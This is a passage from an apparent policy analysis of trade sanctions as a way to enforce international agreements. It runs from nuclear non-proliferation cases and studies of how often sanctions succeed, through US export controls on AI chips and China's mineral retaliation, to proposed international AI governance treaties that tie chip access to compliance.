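The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, decides by consensus and has no legal power over them. Its controls deny nuclear exports to states that want a weapon and offer them as a reward to states that want nuclear energy, but the reward is worth little to a country that does not plan to build reactors.

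If the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its inspection agreement, it can report the state to the United Nations Security Council, which can order every country to impose sanctions. But any of the five recognised nuclear powers can veto those sanctions.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from the country. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 but still planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States threatened to withhold loans for a power reactor and hinted that the alliance was at risk. Canada threatened to cancel the sale of another reactor. South Korea dropped the French plant in early 1976.

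South Korea lost no output from the threats, because nobody had to carry them out. Pape counts the case as one of only five clear successes for economic sanctions between 1914 and 1990, although he considers the reasons for South Korea's decision quite unclear. Trade was not the only pressure, since South Korea also faced a hostile neighbour and depended on American troops.

A state that loses its protector needs a nuclear weapon more, so threatening to withdraw protection works only if the state would be dangerously exposed before it could finish building one. That was true of South Korea in 1976 and of Taiwan, which relied on the United States for arms and reactor fuel.

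Taiwan promised in 1976 to stop separating plutonium but carried on, so Pape classes the case as a failure. An earlier edition of Hufbauer and colleagues' study had called it a success. The programme ended in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States with documents about it and Washington made Taiwan shut down the reactor the programme relied on. American pressure did stop Taiwan, but only after about 12 years and with the defector's help. A trade penalty alone might not have been enough, because without the defector the United States might not have known how far the work had gone.

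### India

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had no treaty obligation to forgo nuclear weapons. The suppliers' embargo badly slowed its civilian nuclear programme, and by 2008 many of its nuclear power stations were running well below capacity for lack of uranium. But India developed its own reactors and plutonium plants, and the embargo did not stop it from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. The United States imposed automatic sanctions after the tests, exempted farm exports within months, and lifted most of the remaining measures in 2001.

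In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule requiring full inspections. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to IAEA inspectors and continue a voluntary halt to testing. It could use the other reactors however it liked and did not have to give up any weapons. The United States pushed for the exemption because it wanted India as a partner and a counterweight to China. Several smaller suppliers objected but eventually gave way.

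India's exemption weakened the bargain for everyone else, though defenders of the deal could point out that it brought more reactors under inspection after 34 years in which exclusion had failed to disarm India. A state that had refused the treaty now received much of what members got for giving up weapons, and China used the precedent to defend its own reactor sales to Pakistan. Using data on violations of nuclear non-proliferation rules, Kaplow (2014) finds that states comply less when an institution has a poor record of compliance, at least where each state's restraint depends on that of others. This finding may not apply to India's exemption, which was a legal change to the suppliers' policy rather than a breach.

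### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions within days, but for ten years they covered mainly arms, nuclear goods and luxuries. They became severe only in 2016 and 2017, when the Council banned North Korea's main exports, including coal, textiles and seafood, and limited its oil imports. By South Korean estimates, North Korea's exports fell by 86 per cent in 2018.

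By then North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests. Its government did care about the sanctions. At a summit in 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to close the country's main nuclear complex if the United States lifted the most damaging sanctions. President Trump refused because the offer left other facilities and the existing weapons in place. North Korea has kept its weapons and since built more.

The United States had almost no trade with North Korea to cut off. Hufbauer and colleagues observe that long-standing US sanctions had already used up most of Washington's economic leverage, while other governments worried about regional stability. China, which accounts for nearly all of North Korea's trade, could have made the penalty far heavier but did not want the regime next door to collapse, so the second of the five conditions above was not met. Enforcement weakened further in 2024, when Russia,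 which was buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

### Iran

Sanctions had more success with Iran for a time. The IAEA reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation of undeclared activities, and the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions. In 2012 the United States and the European Union went much further by targeting Iran's oil and banks, and its oil exports roughly halved. In 2015 Iran agreed to accept closer inspections and to limit enrichment, which concentrates the type of uranium needed for reactor fuel or bombs. In return, the sanctions over its nuclear programme were to be lifted or suspended.

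The deal prevented permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to block the return of UN sanctions. Any of the main participants could declare a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that suspension.

Iran had no comparable protection. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran to be within the deal's limits. A contributor to a scholarly discussion published by ISSF sees this as a sign of how tempting it is for a president to abandon a commitment made by the other political party.

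A state has little reason to comply if it expects to be punished anyway. Suppose sanctions would cost a state 10. It is certain to face them if it breaks the agreement, but has a 40 per cent chance of facing them even if it complies. Complying then saves it only 6 on average, so the sanctions lose 40 per cent of their deterrent effect.

Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* reports that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The deal had capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Britain, France and Germany then triggered the return of UN sanctions, which took effect in September 2025.

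The device formally restored the sanctions, but it could not make other states enforce them. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reports that China and Russia reject the legitimacy of the committee that oversees the sanctions and have effectively blocked its work. A second war began in February 2026 with further strikes on nuclear sites. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again. Because China and Russia voted against, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (Arms Control Association, 2026) considers Council action unlikely.

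Iran has said that it will accept inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, and argues that the strikes have made it impossible to reach the bombed sites safely. Inspectors work at its Bushehr power station, but in late October 2026 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that they still could not account for the enriched uranium. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reports that remote monitoring had found no attempt to repair the damaged facilities. On present evidence, the sanctions deserve little credit for the lack of repairs, since two bombing campaigns and the threat of a third are a more obvious explanation.

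Iran's record before 2018 is still the best evidence that heavy sanctions can limit a programme already under way. The sanctions worked when most of Iran's customers took part and Iran had a clear way to get them lifted. Libya's case was similar. It gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and Hufbauer and colleagues regard the promise to lift sanctions as an important part of that deal.

### How often sanctions work

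Beyond these cases, Hufbauer and colleagues examined 174 episodes of economic sanctions from 1914 to 2000. Because some had several targets, goals or phases, they counted 204 observations. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the country imposing sanctions got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a result of 9 or more as a success.

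| Goal | Observations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening a country's military | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 30% |
| All | 204 | 34% |

A score of 9 means only that sanctions made a modest contribution to a goal that was partly achieved. Sanctions succeeded in 46 per cent of cases where the two sides had been on cordial terms and in 19 per cent where they had been hostile. Excluding Iraq, sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 per cent of national income when they succeeded and 1.6 per cent when they failed. These results fit the contrast between South Korea and North Korea, since friendly countries usually have more trade, aid and protection to lose.

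Pape rejected the similar success rate in the 1990 edition, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases. He credits sanctions only if the target makes a significant concession after they are threatened or imposed, and no other explanation is more convincing. He removed 18 of the 40 because force had decided the outcome, eight because the target had not conceded, six because they were ordinary trade disputes, and three because they were unclear. That left five successes, about 4 per cent of the 115 cases. Excluding the cases he thought did not belong in the data raised the rate to 6 per cent.

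Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the study, disputed Pape's recount, and he defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Their results differ largely because Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions helped, while Pape asks whether they worked without force. CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019) reports an academic consensus that sanctions bring some meaningful change in about 40 per cent of cases, which is much closer to Hufbauer and colleagues' result.

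For a weapons agreement, Pape's doubts about sanctions where security is at stake matter more than his exact count. He argues that nationalism leads people to endure great hardship for interests they see as vital, and that governments find substitutes and shift the burden onto groups with little power. He would expect sanctions to work best on minor issues, so the 51 per cent rate for modest goals is a poor guide here. The 1990 edition gave nuclear non-proliferation as an example of a modest goal, but a state that wants the bomb for its survival is unlikely to see it that way.

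But Pape leaves strategic embargoes out of his count, and they can succeed where coercion fails. By his figures, UN sanctions cost Iraq 48 per cent of its national income for over five years without making its government give in. After the 2003 invasion, American-led investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that its ability to restart the programme had steadily decayed. Together, UN inspections and sanctions had largely achieved the aim of an embargo, although Iraqi civilians suffered greatly.

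### States that never start

All these success rates, like the record of CITES suspensions, leave out the states that give in earliest. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this omission has hidden the main effect of sanctions on the spread of nuclear weapons.

Suppose 20 governments each value a nuclear weapon at 10. Sixteen of them depend on the United States and would lose 15 if it imposed sanctions. The other four have few ties to it and would lose only 4. Without a threat of sanctions, all 20 start a programme. With a credible threat, the 16 dependent states never start. The other four go ahead, the United States sanctions them, and none stops, because 10 is still more than 4. Anyone who counted only the sanctions imposed would find no successes in four cases, although the threat had prevented 16 of the 20 programmes.

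If one of the 16 did not believe the threat, it might start a programme and then abandon it once the United States showed it was serious. The count would then be one success in five. Miller's *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* gives Taiwan as an example, because it depended on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

The example can also overstate deterrence. If ten of the 16 dependent states had never wanted a weapon, only ten governments would have started a programme without the threat, and the threat would have stopped six of them. To measure deterrence, a researcher has to estimate how many states would have started a programme without the threat.

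Miller compares states that depended on the United States to different degrees between 1950 and 2000. He finds that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing them into law, sanctions have deterred dependent states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have failed to halt those already under way. The change in which states seek the bomb fits his argument. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), he contrasts earlier seekers friendly to the United States, such as France, Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, with later ones: Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. Brown University's *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen states began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple afterwards.

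In the same period, most states also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suppliers tightened their controls. Dependence on the United States also usually brings American protection, which makes a nuclear weapon less necessary. Miller's measure of dependence includes security as well as trade, so his results are stronger evidence for the effect of threatening the whole relationship than for the effect of threatening trade alone.

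The threat of sanctions is also less credible when the United States has competing priorities. It cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of Pakistan's enrichment programme. Two years later it resumed the aid because it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and Pakistan went on to build nuclear weapons.

Another reason sanctions deter better than they reverse is that a weapons project is worth more to a government once it is under way. In the earlier example with imported equipment, the project was worth 12.2 before it began. A year later, the government has already spent the 4 and is a year from a weapon worth 20, so finishing the project is worth 20 × 0.9 = 18. A penalty of 15 would have kept the government from starting but is now too small to make it stop.

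## Export controls on AI chips: leverage, substitution and retaliation

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. In Pape's terms these controls are a strategic embargo, meant to slow a rival down rather than to enforce an agreement. China cannot end them by joining a treaty or obeying a rule, so they do not test whether a trade penalty would persuade a government to limit its AI development. But they are the best evidence so far of how much a large country suffers when it loses access to AI chips, and of how it can retaliate.

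### A supply chain with few suppliers

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips but has no factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes its H200 chip, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to avoid leaving them idle. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of this memory. *Data Insights*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, identifies the memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025.

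This concentration gives the suppliers' governments leverage. A country cut off by one wheat exporter can buy from another, but only ASML makes EUV machines, and a newcomer would need many years to develop one. An embargo therefore needs the cooperation of only a few governments. The United States can also act partly alone, because it claims authority over foreign-made chips that rely on American technology, including those that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

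With so few suppliers, however, any one of them can undermine the embargo. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, but the company still sells less advanced machines there. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026 (Heffernan, 2026, *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*).

### From the first controls to December 2026

The first controls covered AI chips above a set performance level and the equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for China, and the United States tightened the limits in October 2023. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* notes that a further expansion in December 2024 added high-bandwidth memory.

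In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) infers that one aim was to concentrate the training of the largest models in the United States and trusted partner countries. But the rule would also have restricted friendly countries, and both they and American industry objected. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew most of the rule only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

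The administration also loosened the controls on China. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the earlier limits, but reversed the decision in July. In December, after meeting President Xi Jinping, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the licence terms set in January 2026. Exports to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff on them.

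Few of the chips reached China, at first because deliveries were slow and later because Beijing held them back. In July 2026 an American official told Congress that very few had been shipped (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China approved limited deliveries in August, but only under its own import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s without explaining why.

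The US tightened the controls again on 19 November 2026. Until then, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), presented its new rule as a way to stop companies from using such rentals to get around the existing limits. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100 chips (Nvidia's leading model in 2022). Data centres already above this threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

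The rule resembles ICCAT's move from targeting flag states to targeting ships, because it applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they do their computing. But ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* points out that the rule does not yet cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia.

### How much the controls have hurt

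China has far less computing power for AI than the United States. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 70 per cent of the world total and China about 15 per cent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that China had the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI had put the world total at more than 15 million in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

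The controls did not cause all of this gap. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, and they would probably have outspent their Chinese rivals anyway.

China's own chips are weaker and harder to make. Heffernan cites estimates by CNAS, an American think tank, that Huawei's Ascend 950 is about half as powerful as the H100. CNAS also estimated in September 2026 that only 26 per cent of the chips from the most advanced process at SMIC, China's main chip foundry, were usable, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC. China also has trouble making memory. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making a type that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

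Smuggling has offset part of the loss, although nobody knows how much. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, smuggled chips provided about a fifth of China's supply of computing by late 2026, and rented chips nearly a quarter. If so, the controls in force before November 2026 did not stop Chinese companies from getting over 40 per cent of their computing through smuggling and rental.

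Export controls have held back Chinese AI models less than the gap in computing power suggests. In December 2026 Hindustan Times reported that China's best models had for some time been only about six months behind American ones. Chinese developers have found ways to train models with less computing power. Some have also trained models on the answers of more capable ones, a method called distillation, which makes it easier to follow the leaders than to overtake them.

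In the nuclear example above, a six-month delay would cut the weapon's value by only about 5 per cent. The same delay could matter much more in AI if the first country to automate AI research gained a lasting advantage.

The new limits on rented chips may widen the lag. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a third of the computing China can use to train its most advanced models. In its model, each 10 percentage points of rented computing that the rule stops delays the growth of China's training computing by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028, so stopping 60 per cent would delay it by a little over six months. The delay in the models themselves would probably be shorter, for the reasons just given. These estimates are rough. In April ChinaTalk put rented chips at more than a third of all China's computing, but its revised model put them at about a fifth in November.

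*US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin 2026) reports that the next model from the Chinese developer Zhipu was due in November but may not appear until 2027. Moonshot, another developer, releases a major model roughly every six months. A person familiar with the company said this interval could grow to more than a year if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing.

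### Do controls speed up self-supply?

Critics such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that strict controls push China to build its own chip industry, and that selling to China would keep it dependent on American technology. Supporters, including the AI company Anthropic, think the next few years may decide who leads in AI, so a temporary advantage is worth having even if China eventually catches up. ICLE describes the dispute as largely about timing.

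Chinese chipmakers are gaining customers. The bank UBS expects them to supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. Huawei had a fifth of the market in 2025, about double its share two years earlier. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April 2026 that China was trying to bring nearly every part of the supply chain home.

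Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market can rise without any increase in their production. Suppose China buys 100 AI chips a year, of which 20 are domestic. If export controls reduce imports from 80 to 30 and domestic production stays the same, the domestic share doubles to 40 per cent, although China gets only half as many chips a year as before.

Restrictions on chips guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, but restrictions on chipmaking equipment make it harder for them to expand. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, argues that shortages could speed the switch to domestic chips, but it quotes an industry expert who says the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck.

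Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates both effects under two scenarios. In the first, the United States makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud providers. In the second, it enforces strict controls on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The estimates give American computing in 2030 as a multiple of the computing available to Chinese companies.

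| | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given growth in Chinese production, the gap is wider under strict controls. The critics are right only if the controls themselves cause the faster growth. In that case, the gap in 2030 would be 5 times under either policy, and the United States would have given up its sales to China without widening it. But the United States would still have had a larger lead in the meantime, with a gap of 12 times in 2027 compared with 7 under the deals.

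Beijing's response to the H200 also weakens the case for selling chips to China. When the United States offered better chips, the Chinese government kept most of them out to protect demand for domestic ones. Critics could reply that years of controls had taught Beijing not to rely on American supplies, but if so, lifting the controls now could not restore the old dependence.

The evidence suggests that export controls on AI chips have slowed China's AI developers while giving its chipmakers more customers. The controls will therefore probably provide less leverage as Chinese chip production improves.

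### China's leverage over minerals

China dominates another part of the same supply chain. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate semiconductors as a strength of the G7 countries and their partners, and critical raw materials as a strength of China. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for cars, weapons and industrial machinery.

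In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for tighter chip controls. Its leverage varies by mineral. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites American government estimates that in 2025 China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium but only 36 per cent of mined antimony.

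China's rare-earth controls had a larger effect. China introduced them in April 2025, during a tariff war with the United States, and some foreign car factories had to halt production within weeks. In October it greatly expanded the controls and added new ones on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to The News International's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Some of the October rules applied to foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, much as American rules apply to foreign chips made with American technology.

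Soon afterwards, Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed on a truce. China suspended the October controls and the minerals ban for about a year. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a new rule that would have extended its export blacklist to many subsidiaries of listed companies. The Straits Times credits China's mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down.

The truce still holds, but only through short extensions. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the October controls by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A week later the United States issued its rule on rented chips, and China threatened countermeasures if Washington enforced it (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). Yet on 24 November, after another summit,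 China also extended its suspension of the minerals ban, to 27 January.

### What retaliation does to a threat

A country can deter a chip control by threatening to retaliate, even if it would lose more from the control than the other country would lose from the retaliation. Suppose a control would benefit the United States by 6 and harm China by 10. China could respond with a mineral ban that harms the United States by 8 and China by 3, and offer to lift the ban if the United States drops the control. The United States would accept, because it would give up 6 to avoid losing 8. China expects this, so it is willing to lose 3 to recover 10. The United States expects the ban, so it does not impose the control.

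A milder control could stay in place, because China would not spend 3 to remove a control that cost it only 2. Doubts about enforcement can also lead China to leave a control alone. If China sees only a one-in-four chance that the United States will enforce a control costing 10, its expected loss is 2.5, so it does better to wait than to spend 3.

This may help explain China's restraint in November 2026. The rule on rented chips was severe as written, but Beijing had reason to hope that Trump would soften it. China also stood to lose more than mineral sales if it retaliated. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia García Herrero argues that new rare-earth controls would destroy the truce, and that China should negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's team.

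A country can make its threat more credible by reducing its own exposure. If stockpiles and new mines cut the harm from China's mineral ban from 8 to 5, the United States would keep a control worth 6. China's effort to make its own chips likewise reduces its exposure, so each country is trying to weaken the other's leverage while preserving its own.

Refusing to sell chips also has a direct cost to the seller, but it may be small while demand is high enough for other customers to buy every chip that China cannot. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia replied that its total revenue would not suffer because it had a large backlog of orders. If the market weakened, Nvidia would have a stronger reason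 to lobby against the rule.

### When controls are for sale

The United States has repeatedly treated its chip controls as negotiable. It suspended the blacklist rule as part of the 2025 truce. Phenomenal World (2025) reported that when the United States loosened chip export controls earlier that year, some China hawks assumed it wanted concessions in trade talks. The H200 licences followed a summit and brought the government a tariff on each chip. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people as saying that the official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

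The pattern continued after the November rule. Trump suggested that the United States might sell China chips from Blackwell, the generation after the H200, in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). He also helped Huang return as head of Nvidia less than two weeks after Huang resigned during a scandal over chips reaching China. ChinaTalk now doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy that fully commits to neither deals nor strict controls.

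Export controls are a weaker penalty when the target can get them lifted by making an unrelated concession, because it then loses only what it concedes. Suppose a state gains 3 by free riding and would lose 10 under export controls. It would normally comply. But if it could get the controls lifted by buying farm goods it did not want, at a loss of 2, it could free ride, buy the goods and still gain 1. The threat of controls would then have secured a trade deal without solving the original problem.

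Governments have to be willing to lift a penalty once the target complies, as they promised to do for Iran in 2015. The United States has offered China no such terms on AI. So far China has obtained relief through trade talks and by threatening to withhold minerals, without accepting any limit on the AI systems it develops.

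## Proposed AI agreements that use trade access as the penalty

Several researchers have designed agreements under which only states that accepted common safety rules could buy advanced AI chips. One design would also bar products that depend on a non-member's AI from members' markets. No government has adopted any of these designs.

### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states whose AI laws met an agreed minimum standard and whose regulators could enforce them. Each state would license and inspect its own companies.

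The standard might require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The calculation threshold would need regular revision. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed developers, and a state that let data centres ignore this rule could lose its certificate.

Each country's own regulators would inspect its AI companies, because inspectors may learn how a company builds its models and no state with a leading AI industry wants foreign officials to have that knowledge.

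The plan by Trager and colleagues covers only civilian AI, so a government could keep its certificate while running a dangerous military project. They accept this gap because companies do most of the advanced AI work and arms control is slow. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the US government.

Two trade rules would make the certificate valuable. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and they would not export chips or other AI inputs to those states. The import rule would hurt countries that sell AI or use it to make exports, while the export rule would hurt those that want to build AI and cannot make their own chips.

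### The models from aviation, shipping and finance

The proposal borrows from three existing systems in which an international body assesses states and national governments impose the consequences.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits each state's aviation regulator and publishes the results. It cannot ground an aircraft, but the American aviation authority can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China and the European Union have related rules. Even a careful airline can lose business because its home regulator is weak, so it has a reason to press its government for better regulation.

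The International Maritime Organization audits states in a similar way and leaves enforcement to national ports. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering. It checks both a country's laws and whether they achieve 11 practical outcomes, and it lists countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. They concede that it is hard to tell how much money laundering itself has changed.

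They also note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of that decline. Governments also agree far more about air safety than about AI, because a state might well expect loosely regulated AI, unlike unsafe planes, to give it an advantage over its rivals.

Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues as more general evidence that treaties with enforcement provisions tied to trade and finance are the most likely to work. But many successful treaties of this kind regulate trade or finance itself, so they show little about using trade to enforce an agreement on something else.

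### Punishing as a condition of membership

The most original part of the proposal addresses members' reluctance to punish offenders. After a transition period, a state could keep its certificate only if its own laws banned imports from and exports to uncertified states. A member that still allowed this trade would lose its certificate and face the same bans.

Suppose the agreement has five members, and trade between any two of them is worth 3 to each, as in the five-country game with b = 3. If one member breaks the rules and loses its certificate, each of the other four must give up its trade with the offender, worth 3. A member that keeps trading with the offender saves that 3 but loses its own certificate and trade worth 9 with the remaining three, so it does better to enforce the ban.

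This reasoning depends on the other members enforcing the rules too, so enforcement is another coordination game. If only one of the remaining three would cut off a member that kept trading, that member would save 3 and lose 3. If none would, it could ignore the ban without penalty.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few of the largest markets left, a series of other members might follow, leaving either a version of the agreement in which enforcement was optional or no agreement at all. The strict version would also be harder to start, because founding members would have to commit to punishing states they might prefer to spare.

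Somebody must still decide that a state has failed to comply, and may be reluctant to do so. CITES members declined to suspend Cambodia's macaque trade despite the secretariat's findings, and a certifying body might be just as lenient towards an important supplier. The proposal suggests reserving board seats for the leading AI states, as the IAEA does for leading nuclear states. This would make those states more willing to join but also give them influence over decisions about their own compliance.

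The reward for certification is also uncertain. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for buying advanced chips, because governments also restrict them for other reasons. If the United States would refuse to sell China its best chips even after certification, China would not lose access to them by failing. The threat to China's exports would then be the only trade penalty.

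### Chips in return for safeguards

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes restricting access to chips as the only trade penalty. An international agency would develop safeguards for the largest AI models and check whether states followed them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. This is based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule that nuclear equipment may be sold only under inspection.

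Belfield would introduce the penalty last, after three preparatory steps:

1. Chipmakers and large buyers would record every advanced chip in a registry. Six companies could begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Suppliers would document each change of custody, and auditors might visit them to check that no chips had gone missing.
3. New chips would have built-in security features, which could confirm their location, limit how they connect to one another or allow remote enforcement.

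As with the existing controls, only a few supplier states would have to cooperate. The restriction would also be narrow, since Belfield and colleagues estimate that the most advanced AI chips account for fewer than one in 400,000 chips. A state outside the agreement could still buy processors for its cars and phones, so the penalty would mainly affect its AI industry.

Belfield argues that states with strict rules will not want to sell chips to a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI companies by regulating them loosely, as a tax haven attracts money. This gives suppliers a motive to join in, like the one leakage gave members of the Montreal Protocol. But a supplier that refuses to sell also loses sales, and it may hope that other suppliers will refuse instead.

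Of the three objections Belfield himself raises, the first is that a ban encourages smuggling, domestic chipmaking and methods that need fewer chips. He replies that existing controls already encourage all of these, that smuggling was small, and that states were years or decades from supplying their own chips. The later smuggling estimates discussed above make that reply much weaker. The second objection is that the agreement would divide the world into states that may have powerful AI and states that may not, as critics say the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with nuclear weapons.

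The third objection is that the agreement would antagonise China. Belfield answers that China already faces chip controls, and that the agreement would at least give it a way to get them relaxed. But he also thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. If China could not join, it could not use the agreement to get the controls relaxed.

### A halt led by the United States and China

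The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers fear that artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades.

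The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, less than developers had used for some models by 2025, and require approval for runs above 10²². Members would restrict research that made AI more capable. They would also put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level.

Trade would depend on membership:

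| Goods | Sales to members | Sales to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Normally approved, and tracked | Normally refused |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the United States and China both agree | Normally refused |
| Other advanced chips and equipment for making them | Unrestricted | Only with permission |

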